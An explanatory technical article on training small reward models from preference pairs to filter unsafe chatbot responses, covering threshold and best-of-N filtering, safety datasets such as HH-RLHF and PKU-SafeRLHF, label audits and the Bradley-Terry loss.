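# Training small reward models on preference pairs to filter unsafe responses

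## What a reward model is and how it can filter responses

A reward model is a language model modified to score text instead of generating it. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses people would prefer. Developers mostly use reward models to train chat assistants, but the scores can also be used to filter unsafe responses. One model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a rule based on the score determines whether the user sees it. Because a reward model learns from pairs of responses, its usefulness as a filter depends on how well its ability to rank pairs carries over to reliably blocking unsafe responses.

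### From predicting words to giving a score

Every language model starts with pretraining. A program runs huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) slightly better. The resulting model is trained to continue text, not to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. The model outputs the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names George W. Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

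That further training begins with instruction tuning, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but only on carefully written questions and answers. Later stages usually teach it which answers people prefer and which requests to refuse. A checkpoint is a saved set of parameters, and an instruct checkpoint is one saved after this training. The base model of a reward model is the checkpoint it starts from, which may be only pretrained or already instruction-tuned.

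Developers can turn a language model into a reward model by replacing its last layer. As the network processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. The last layer normally converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Its replacement, a linear head, multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to give one number. The head usually uses the last token's hidden state, because each hidden state draws only on the text up to that point, and only the last one covers the whole response.

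The head is very small compared with the rest of the network. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model for images and video built from a 4-billion-parameter network. The network's hidden state has 2,560 entries, so an ordinary linear head would need 2,560 weights. The model uses a two-layer head with about 2.6 million weights instead, which is still less than a thousandth of the network's size. A reward model's ability to assess a response therefore comes almost entirely from the network behind the head.

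A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt with the better one marked. In an example from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen response declines and explains the risk of infection, scarring and disease, while the rejected response calls the job "an exciting and fun project" and starts listing the materials. Training on this pair raises the refusal's score relative to the guide's.

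Answering is sometimes better than refusing. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) treats a question about violence in a fictional story as one that deserves a reply, so the answer is labelled as chosen and the refusal as rejected. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests or, in a reward model, scoring a refusal above a harmless answer.

The Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices. It assumes that the chance of people preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores, passed through a logistic curve:

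$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring response an 88% chance, and a lead of 4 gives it 98%. Training uses a loss function based on this formula to adjust the model's parameters so that the choices people made are as probable as possible.

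Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952, in a statistics paper on ranking things by paired comparison. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games using human choices between short clips of play. Lambert treats their paper as the primary reference for the modern method. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, first for narrow tasks such as summarising. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe for assistants: instruction tuning, then training a reward model on human comparisons, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. That year Anthropic also published similar work on its own assistant, and ChatGPT followed with nearly the same methods as InstructGPT.

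### Threshold filters, best-of-N and guard classifiers

A reward model that serves as a filter stays in use after training and scores the responses of another language model, the generator.

A threshold filter blocks every response that scores below a fixed value. The user then gets a stock refusal, or the generator tries again. The filter can let an unsafe response through (a miss) or block a safe one (a false alarm). Raising the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against using a single fixed threshold for all safety categories, because they differ in how common unsafe content is and how serious mistakes are.

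In best-of-N, the generator writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues used 16 responses per prompt when they tested reward models this way. The scores only have to rank responses to the same prompt correctly, which is close to what the reward model learned in training. Best-of-N requires N times as much generation and scoring as a single response, and because it has no threshold, it returns a response even when all N are bad.

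The obvious alternative to both is a guard classifier, which is trained on single responses labeled safe or unsafe rather than on comparisons. Meta's Llama Guard is the usual example. A guard classifier's cutoff has a clear meaning because the labels define what counts as safe. In *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), Llama Guard filters responses at a cutoff of 0.5, while a separate reward model measures how useful they are. The paper argues that the combined system performs worst at the cutoff, so its method trains the generator to produce responses that score well away from it on either side.

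In an experiment in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026), a reasoning model wrote 20 responses to each prompt. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 scored them from −1 to 1, and GPT-4 separately judged whether each was safe. The share of safe responses rose steeply as scores approached the cutoff at zero, then levelled off at about 90%. Higher scores above the cutoff added almost no safety, which favours accepting any response above it over searching for the highest-scoring one. However, GPT-4 still judged roughly one in ten of the accepted responses unsafe. The paper calls Llama Guard a "reward model", a term often used in this field for any model that returns a score. But Llama Guard's scores come from labels, so this result is not evidence that the safety of responses would level off at zero with a model trained on preference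 pairs.

Training on comparisons seems to help models judge degrees of harm. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026), the only model with an explicit reward-modelling objective was by a wide margin the best at picking the less severe of two violations. The test somewhat favoured this model, since much of it came from the same pair-building procedure as the model's training data. The result still makes sense, because comparisons teach a model how far a response lies from the boundary that safe/unsafe labels teach it to find.

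### Better is not the same as acceptable

Suppose the generator answers the tattoo-gun request twice. Both answers are full building guides, but one includes a warning about sterile needles. A person asked to pick the better answer will pick the one with the warning. Training on this pair teaches the reward model to score that answer higher, but the pair doesn't record that a filter should block both.

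Rho and Lee (2025) argue in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that a model trained on preference pairs can rank responses but cannot determine whether any of them is acceptable. Annotators of the public dataset HelpSteer2-Preference could supply this missing information by marking that neither response was valid, but the dataset's creators dropped those examples before training.

A reward model predicts preferences from the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, one could also add 10 to the scores for one prompt and subtract 5 from the scores for another without changing the fit to the training data. The pairs therefore don't determine what a score of zero means, or whether a score of 1 on a question about needles is as good as a score of 1 on a request for a poem. When Lambert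 and colleagues plotted the scores of many public reward models, few of the distributions were centred on zero.

A threshold chosen on labelled examples may still work tolerably well, because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts and so tends to score responses to similar prompts on a similar scale. The training objective does not guarantee this, so the threshold's performance needs to be measured.

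Best-of-N has the same problem, even though it never compares scores across prompts. If the generator seldom writes anything acceptable for a given prompt, the winner is only the least bad of N bad responses. Each extra response also adds another chance that a bad one will be scored too highly. Rho and Lee measured the effect on film reviews, using a model of 270 million parameters and a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. They even let the simulated judges reject both options, which gave their reward model a real zero point. Across 1,000 prompts, the number of winners wrongly scored as acceptable still rose from 104 with one response per prompt to 210 with 32. The winners' average quality also rose, so the average alone would have shown steady improvement. The experiment was small and did not involve safety, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject.

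### Why people want small ones

The small reward models discussed here range from under 100 million to about 8 billion parameters. Their main advantage is that they take less compute to run, which matters because a filter has to score every response the generator produces. An ordinary reward model needs one forward pass (a single run of the text through the network) per response, so best-of-N with 16 responses needs 16 passes. A large language model that writes out its verdict as text is slower still because it generates the verdict token by token.

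Reward model computation adds up fastest in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes a typical run with 512 prompts per batch, 8 responses per prompt and 100,000 batches, which requires about 400 million forward passes of the reward model. Doubling the model's speed, for instance by using 350 million parameters instead of 7 billion, can save days of processor time on a large cluster. A filter on a busy service also needs many forward passes, for as long as the service runs.

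Malik and colleagues, who worked mainly on Nvidia H100 processors, found that an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8 minutes to score their whole test and a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 30. The test has more than 7,000 responses, so the smaller model scores roughly 15 a second.

A filter's size also determines whether it can run on the user's own hardware, which keeps private conversations off other people's servers. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes of memory, as much as many good consumer graphics cards have. A model with 350 million parameters needs 0.7 gigabytes, which most laptops have free. Storing each parameter in one byte halves both figures. Modest hardware can also be enough for training. Rho and Lee trained all their models on a single Nvidia T4, a fairly old data-centre card.

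### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Many of the published numbers on reward models come from two public tests, both created by groups led by the Allen Institute for AI. RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, consists of preference pairs. The reward model scores both responses in each pair, and its pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, mostly compares one good response with three bad ones, and the good one has to score higher than all three.

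| | RewardBench (2024) | RewardBench 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2,985 pairs | 1,865 prompts |
| Responses per prompt | 2 | 4, except in Ties |
| Score from guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Parts | chat 358, hard chat 456, safety 740, reasoning 1,431 | factuality 475, precise instruction following 160, mathematics 183, safety 450, focus 495, ties 102 |

The four-way format is much harder than a single comparison. A model that wins each comparison 90% of the time would get only 73% of the four-way items right if the three comparisons were independent. Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, partly for this reason and partly because most of the prompts are new and come from real users. The Ties part instead uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on it if it scores every right answer above every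 wrong one and scores the right answers similarly.

The safety sections of these benchmarks matter most for a filter. In RewardBench, 490 of the 740 safety pairs have a refusal or another harmless reply as the chosen response. For 200 of those, GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals and an uncensored version of the small model Mistral 7B wrote the harmful replies. The other 250 pairs test for over-refusal, using harmless prompts that contain alarming words and chosen responses that answer them. A model that always favoured the more cautious response would therefore score 66%. Every safety item in RewardBench 2 compares one response that declines with three that comply, so the same model could score 100% there.

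## Collecting and cleaning the preference pairs

A reward model learns whatever sense of "better" its annotators applied. A safety filter needs pairs in which annotators preferred a safe response to an unsafe one, but the annotators of many public pairs used other criteria. The datasets HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF appear often in work on safety reward models.

### How annotators labelled the main datasets

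Anthropic released HH-RLHF in 2022. HH stands for "helpful and harmless", and Anthropic collected the two kinds of pair in separate conversations. In the helpfulness part, crowdworkers asked an assistant for help and picked the more helpful of two responses. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful responses, and the dataset marks the less harmful of the two as chosen. The dataset has about 170,000 pairs, roughly 45,000 of them in the harmlessness part. It doesn't label individual responses as safe or unsafe, so either response in a pair may be safe or harmful.

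Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University built *BeaverTails* to get both judgments on the same responses. They took provocative questions, mostly from an earlier Anthropic collection, and had Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, write several responses to each. More than 70 annotators with at least a college-level education then worked in two stages. They first checked each response, together with its question, against 14 categories of harm such as privacy violation, self-harm and terrorism. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. A dangerous question can still get a safe response, such as one that steers the user towards something harmless.

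In the second stage, annotators ranked several responses to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Accurate instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness. Under a fixed rule, every safe response ranked above every unsafe one for harmlessness.

The larger BeaverTails release covers 99,734 distinct question-response combinations, with more than three annotations each on average, and has 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 81.68% of safety labels, but on only 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, where random choices would agree half the time. The rule about safe and unsafe responses settles comparisons between one of each, so most of the disagreement probably comes from pairs in which both responses are safe or both are unsafe.

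Low agreement between annotators limits how well any reward model can appear to perform. Suppose each pair has a right answer and annotators make mistakes independently and equally often. Agreement of 61% then means each annotator is right about 73% of the time, because 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61. A perfect reward model would agree with only about 73% of one annotator's harmlessness comparisons. The same calculation gives 90% for safety labels, which is a good reason to collect them.

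The same group's next dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), has more detailed labels. It contains 265,000 question-response combinations, each labelled safe or unsafe. The unsafe ones are also labelled with one or more of 19 harm categories and one of three severity levels. The dataset also includes 166,800 comparisons, some with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness and others with a single overall preference. The safety labels also let the group train a cost model whose zero point separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

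| | HH-RLHF | BeaverTails, larger release | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | about 170,000 | 361,903 for each ranking | 166,800 |
| Meaning of "better" | more helpful in one part, less harmful in the other | two separate rankings | two separate rankings or one overall preference |
| Safe/unsafe label for each response | no | yes | yes |
| Harm categories | none | 14 | 19, with three severity levels |

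The 28 annotators of PKU-SafeRLHF followed a written guide. They judged helpfulness first by accuracy, then by useful information and whether the response followed the user's instructions. They judged safety separately, and a safe response counted as safe even if the request was dangerous. Annotators could withdraw a pair if the question made no sense or if judging it required expert knowledge. When two responses had the same severity level, annotators still had to pick the safer one unless the texts were nearly identical.

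GPT-4 suggested labels and explained them before the annotators decided. GPT-4 then inspected 20% of each batch, and the batch went back for relabelling if fewer than 80% of those items passed. Human inspectors sampled another 10% and required 85% to pass. Ordinary annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 82.3% of items and with the human inspectors on 85.1%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the much lower BeaverTails ones, because annotators who have all seen the same suggestion tend to agree, and the published figures don't separate safety labels from rankings.

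### Pairs in which both responses are unsafe

One published example from PKU-SafeRLHF is a request for the best way to break into a government database. Both responses recommend fraudulent emails and explain how they work. Annotators labelled both responses unsafe and severely harmful, but marked one as less harmful. As with the two tattoo-gun guides, the ranking doesn't show that a filter should block both.

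In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) filtered 92,840 preference pairs to get clean data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on such pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified every response as safe or unsafe under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. Kumar and colleagues kept a pair only if the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe, which left 10,931 pairs (11.8%).

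| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before filtering | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Chosen response unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected response safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Kept: chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 6,962 (16.0%) | 3,969 (8.0%) |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Reversed: chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The last three rows follow from the published figures by subtraction. Kumar and colleagues describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as "effectively inverted", but by their judge's count, only about 0.3% of the pairs prefer an unsafe response to a safe one. The main problem is that 82% of the pairs compare two unsafe responses. Those pairs may rank degrees of harm correctly, but they don't show where a filter should separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

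One problem with HH-RLHF is that 85% of its pairs compare two safe responses. Reversed pairs, in which the chosen response is less safe than the rejected one, are rare overall but make up nearly a fifth of the pairs whose responses differ in safety. In one HH-RLHF example, the user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?", and the rejected one declines to give the address. Training on this pair lowers the reward model's score for the refusal.

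Kumar and colleagues describe their HH-RLHF sample as the single-turn pairs, meaning those with one user message. They don't say whether it includes the helpfulness part, but it must, because the sample has 49,388 pairs and the harmlessness part has only about 45,000, many of them from longer conversations. Many of the rejected responses are therefore presumably safe because they answer ordinary questions, just less helpfully than the alternative, so the 87.2% figure doesn't show that Anthropic's harmlessness labels are poor. Before treating "rejected" as "unsafe", it helps to check which part of HH-RLHF a download contains.

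### How far the audit depends on its judge

All these percentages are based on GPT-4o-mini's labels, and Kumar and colleagues didn't repeat the filtering with another model. They did compare GPT-4o-mini with human labels on 200 responses, half of which it had labelled safe and half unsafe. Two of the researchers labelled the responses without seeing the model's labels, then settled their disagreements. GPT-4o-mini matched the final human labels on 93.0% of responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91.0%, Llama Guard 2 on 84.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 82.0%, so filtering with a different model could have produced a noticeably different dataset.

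In 13 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini called a response safe when the humans called it unsafe. The 200 responses were generators' answers to benchmark prompts, so the test doesn't directly measure errors on the audited pairs. If the error rates were the same on those pairs, the share of unsafe chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF would rise slightly, to about 84%, and the share of safe rejected responses in HH-RLHF would fall from 87% to about 76%. Both main findings would still hold. The number of usable pairs is much less certain, because the share of HH-RLHF pairs that belong in the cleaned set would rise from 8% to about 17%.

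The judge rated about 90% of the PKU-SafeRLHF responses unsafe, counting both chosen and rejected, which raises more doubt about the figures for that dataset. Ji and colleagues tested several moderation tools on responses from their dataset, and the published accuracy figures imply that annotators had labelled only about half of those responses unsafe. The 43,452 audited pairs may be an unusually harmful part of the dataset, or GPT-4o-mini may be stricter than the annotators were. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the human safety labels, which PKU-SafeRLHF already has for every response, would help show which explanation is right, but Kumar and colleagues report no such comparison.

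A judge's reliability also depends on the rule it is applying. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 rate responses from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. The more evenly a rule's ratings were spread across the scale, rather than clustered on a few values, the less often the higher-rated response was the one humans had chosen. The correlation was −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Ten rules is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that a judge may be close to guessing on a rule when its ratings are spread almost evenly, which is easy to check.

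It's also unclear how much the cleaning improved training, because Kumar and colleagues never trained on the uncleaned pairs from the same two sources. Their nearest comparison uses 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, each matching a response annotators labelled safe with one they labelled unsafe. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave harmful responses to 72% of test prompts after standard DPO on these pairs, compared with 22% after DPO on the cleaned set, which is a quarter of the size. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 59% and 38%. Cleaner labels are a plausible explanation, but the two sets also differ in their prompts and in the number of pairs per prompt.

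### Do experts prefer the safer response?

Hurried annotators or vague instructions might explain the problems so far. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied experts, using a platform on which clinicians compare answers to medical questions. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 language models, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −1 or −2 meant a clinically meaningful failure.

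The most preferred model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Llama 3.3 70B came second to last in preference but failed in only 6.8%. The models didn't all answer the same questions, which weakens this comparison. Some models had to interpret images such as heart traces, which was much harder.

A better test uses comparisons in which the same clinician both chose between two answers and rated them. In 5,162 such comparisons, clinicians gave the preferred answer a higher harmlessness rating than the other answer 54% of the time, the same rating 42% of the time, and a lower rating 4% of the time. So when the ratings differed, clinicians preferred the answer they rated safer about 93% of the time.

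That record is much better than the paper's title suggests, although clinicians who like an answer may rate it generously on everything. The ties matter more for a filter, because in nearly half the comparisons the choice didn't show which answer was less harmful, and two tied answers could both be safe or both be dangerous.

To examine what predicted the clinicians' choices, Elhassan and colleagues also fitted one statistical model using only the accuracy and harmlessness ratings, and another using only length, clarity and completeness. The first scored 0.551 and the second 0.588, on a measure where zero means no predictive value. A model combining all the features scored only 0.731, so the two groups of features overlap heavily. Completeness is arguably part of good medical advice too. The result shows that a reward model could predict many expert choices without assessing harm, though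 it doesn't show that style matters more than safety.

The researchers then reversed a preference whenever the clinician had rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. Based on how often this happened in the rated comparisons, the reversals would affect at most about 6% of choices, yet they changed the models' ranking. Someone collecting new safety pairs can make the same correction if annotators rate each response and also choose between them.

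### What curation added in Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI, 2025) describes the most detailed public experiment on cleaning preference data for small reward models. The team gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the 26 million that passed their checks. Over 99% of the pairs contained text written by language models.

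Adding more data did not by itself produce better reward models. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of 39 public datasets and another on all of them together. The combined model averaged 68.9 points across seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 of the best single-dataset model. In an experiment with an early 16-million-pair version of the collection, a model trained with 12 million added unchecked pairs did no better than one trained only on the small starting set.

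The checking procedure had two stages. The first began with about 80,000 pairs and ran for eight rounds:

1. Language models described each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good response needed, and how to judge it.
2. Human annotators used these descriptions to verify some of the pairs, which formed the "gold" set. They could consult search engines and strong language models, but had to make the final decision themselves.
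3. The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, the "silver" set, and tested it on the gold set.
4. For each gold pair, the team searched the unchecked pool for similar pairs, taking more of them where the reward model had done badly.
5. A group of language models labelled the new pairs by voting, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples.

The number of similar pairs taken in step 4, k, depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice:

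$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A wrong prediction added eight new pairs to label, a correct prediction with p = 0.6 added four, and a correct prediction with p = 0.95 added one. Most of the new labelling therefore went to the kinds of pair that were hardest for the model.

The second stage used no human labour. The team trained another reward model on only the human-verified pairs. They then kept a pair from the remaining millions if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language-model judges. They also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs. People who checked samples agreed with 86% of the labels the two reward models had kept and 92% of those the models had reversed.

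Experiments on the first round suggest that human work mattered most. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models human-verified examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with giving them none. Over all eight rounds, the version without human guidance levelled off at 74 to 75 points, and the full procedure, including reversed labels, reached 83.

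The way people worked also made a large difference:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting set only | 71.0 |
| Plus pairs from annotators who saw only the conversation and responses | 71.4 |
| Plus pairs from annotators who also saw the descriptions | 72.1 |
| Plus pairs from annotators who followed the full protocol with outside tools | 74.2 |

The same annotators worked on a different set of pairs under each condition. Before the experiment, models trained on those sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from plain human judgment may be noise. The 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is too large to be explained that way.

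These results may carry over only partly to safety. The scores are averages over general benchmarks, and information-seeking and coding questions make up over 70% of the data. Search engines and code execution help annotators check facts and programs, but they don't help them decide whether a vague answer about drugs is acceptable. Liu and colleagues also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs. When they relabelled the gold set with their best combination of people and language models, agreement was 93% on objective pairs and 84% on subjective ones. Many safety judgments are probably closer to the subjective pairs.

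In the tests of public datasets, the model trained only on the harmlessness and red-team part of HH-RLHF came last, averaging 44.8 points and scoring 51.3% on RewardBench, about the same as guessing. This is probably because the preferred response in these pairs is often the more cautious one, whereas most benchmarks reward good answers to ordinary questions.

Safety pairs seem to work better as part of a mixture. Two of the public datasets appear, from their names, to be the same mixture with and without safety data. The one with safety data scored 3 to 9 points higher on the four safety benchmarks, and the two were within about 2 points of each other on the other three benchmarks.

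### Checks before training

A small dataset has one advantage over 40 million pairs: people can read a good part of it. Before training on a few thousand pairs, a developer can do the following:

1. Label both responses in every pair safe or unsafe, and count the four combinations as in the audit table above. Pairs of two unsafe responses are useful for ranking degrees of harm, but the dataset also needs plenty of pairs that cross the line between safe and unsafe.

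2. Test the judge on the dataset itself. Two people can independently label 100 responses that the judge called safe and 100 that it called unsafe. Keeping the groups apart shows which kind of mistake the judge makes. With 100 responses in a group, an error rate of 13% has a margin of about 7 points either way.

3. Try some simple rules, such as always picking the longer response or always picking the refusal. If one of them matches nearly all the labels, the reward model can do equally well by learning that rule. The filter used by Kumar and colleagues creates this risk because every rejected response is unsafe, so no pair shows a harmless answer beating a needless refusal. Their generators still refused fewer than 2% of harmless test prompts on average, but that says little about how a reward model would score refusals. Adding pairs like the over-refusal ones in RewardBench fills the gap.

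4. Look for repeated and contradictory pairs. Liu and colleagues removed pairs with the same conversation, chosen response and rejected response, a check that misses a copy with the labels reversed. They also noticed in early experiments that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting. Combining the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings from PKU-SafeRLHF can create exactly this conflict, since the more helpful response is sometimes the more harmful one.

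5. Keep all pairs with the same prompt together when dividing the data into training and test sets. Kumar and colleagues' BeaverTails set had almost ten pairs per prompt, so a random split would put most prompts on both sides and inflate the test score. Prompts from public benchmarks need to go too. Liu and colleagues searched for shared runs of 13 words, and about 23% of the matches turned out to be false alarms, so it's worth reading the matches before deleting them.

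6. Count the pairs in each harm category. In the cleaned set from Kumar and colleagues, malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of training prompts and fraud 2.5%. After standard DPO, the generators gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test prompts in categories with less than 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% in the others. New pairs for the thin categories needn't cost much. Liu and colleagues paid between $0.10 and $0.70 per annotated pair, which would put 1,000 more at $100 to $700.

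## Fitting the Bradley-Terry model

Once the pairs are clean, a developer can fit the reward model to them. The loss function follows from the Bradley-Terry formula and determines which pairs influence the model most.

### Deriving the loss

Take one preference pair and write $r_c$ for the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ for the score of the rejected one. The gap between them is $\Delta = r_c - r_r$. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, an annotator makes the recorded choice with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$. If annotators judged $n$ pairs independently, the probability of all their choices together, called the likelihood, is a product:

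$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(\Delta_i)$$

With thousands of pairs this product is too small for a computer to store, so programs use its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and peaks at the same parameters. Training software minimises functions by convention, so the last step is to reverse the sign and average over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma(\Delta_i)$$

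Suppose a reward model gives the tattoo-gun refusal a score of 1.2 and the building guide a score of −0.3. The gap is 1.5, the probability of choosing the refusal is 0.818, and the loss is −log 0.818 = 0.201. If the annotator had marked the guide as chosen, the gap would be −1.5, the probability 0.182 and the loss 1.701.

### Which pairs change the model most

The gradient shows how strongly each pair changes the scores. For a single pair with loss $\ell$:

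$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_c} = -(1-\sigma(\Delta)), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_r} = 1-\sigma(\Delta)$$

Each gradient descent step raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one, both in proportion to $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, which is 0.182 in the tattoo-gun example.

| Gap $\Delta$ | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
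| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 | 0.182 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −1.5 | 0.182 | 1.701 | 0.818 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |

The factor that scales each pair's gradient is close to 0 when the model already ranks the pair well, 0.5 when the two scores are tied, and close to 1 when the model firmly ranks the pair wrongly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* incorrectly describes the factor as largest when the two scores are similar.

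A model can score the rejected response above the chosen one because the pair is hard or because its label is wrong, and the loss treats both cases alike. In one HH-RLHF pair, the rejected response declines to give out a senator's home address. If a model already scores that refusal 4 points above the chosen response, the mislabelled pair has a gradient factor of 0.982. A correctly labelled pair with the same 4-point difference has a factor of 0.018, about 55 times smaller.

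Correct labels can still outweigh reversed ones because there are more of them. Suppose a share $q$ of the labels on some kind of pair are right and the rest are reversed. The right ones widen the gap $\Delta$ with total weight $q(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, and the reversed ones narrow it with weight $(1-q)\sigma(\Delta)$. These weights balance when $\sigma(\Delta) = q$, so the gap settles at $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. That is 2.2 points if 90% of labels are right, and 1.0 if 73% are, the rate implied by annotator agreement on harmlessness in BeaverTails. If every label is right, the gap keeps growing as training continues. A wide gap is therefore a sign of consistent labels or long training, not necessarily of a very harmful rejected response.

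When most preference labels are wrong, the model learns to score the worse response higher. Malik and colleagues deliberately flipped preferences in some of their training data, and one of the resulting models scored 6.1% on RewardBench 2, far below chance.

In *Skywork-Reward*, the forerunner of Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built safety pairs from WildGuardMix, a moderation dataset, preferring refusals for harmful prompts and helpful answers for benign ones. An early version of their model already ranked the plain pairs well, so they kept only adversarial ones, whose prompts disguise what the user wants. Training on all of these hurt general ranking more than it helped safety. Training on only those that the early version had ranked correctly improved safety with almost no loss elsewhere.

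They removed every pair whose gradient factor had been above 0.5 under the earlier model. Skywork-Reward-V2 instead looked for pairs similar to those its model got wrong, but it relied on people to verify the labels. Misranked pairs are probably worth including once someone has checked them. Dropping them all is safer than training on bad labels, but it also removes the disguised requests that a filter most needs to learn from.

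*Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives every training pair its own weight in the loss. The method estimates how increasing each weight would change the model's performance on parts of RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style and length of responses. It then retrains the model with weights chosen to make it rely less on surface features.

### Why the scores have no fixed zero

Let $c(x)$ be any amount that depends only on the prompt $x$, and add it to the score of every response to that prompt. It cancels in the gap:

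$$[r(x,y_c) + c(x)] - [r(x,y_r) + c(x)] = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

Adding 10 to both scores in the tattoo-gun example gives 11.2 and 9.7. The gap is still 1.5, so the probability, loss and gradient factor don't change. This offset can differ from prompt to prompt, so preference pairs fix neither a zero point nor a shared scale, and a threshold that suits one prompt may be badly wrong for another.

Pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether scores are comparable across prompts. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei et al., 2026) gives an example with two prompts. The chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for the other. The model ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. *PerSPL* also measures global accuracy, which compares chosen responses with rejected responses to any prompt. The chosen response that scores 1 loses to the rejected response that scores 100,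 so one of the four comparisons fails and global accuracy is 75%.

Global accuracy uses the same held-out pairs as pairwise accuracy, so it needs no new labels. For a safety filter, it is informative only on pairs where the chosen response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe.

In practice, offsets are rarely as extreme as in this example. If the head is linear, with a weight vector $w$, and the hidden states of the two responses are $h_c$ and $h_r$, then

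$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = -(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,(h_c - h_r)$$

The difference $h_c - h_r$ cancels whatever the two hidden states share because they follow the same prompt, so training does not directly encourage a large offset. A constant term in the head gets no gradient. Weight decay, a standard setting that slightly shrinks the weights at every step, reduces any offset created by the random starting weights. Shared parameters also make it hard for the network to give each prompt an arbitrary offset.

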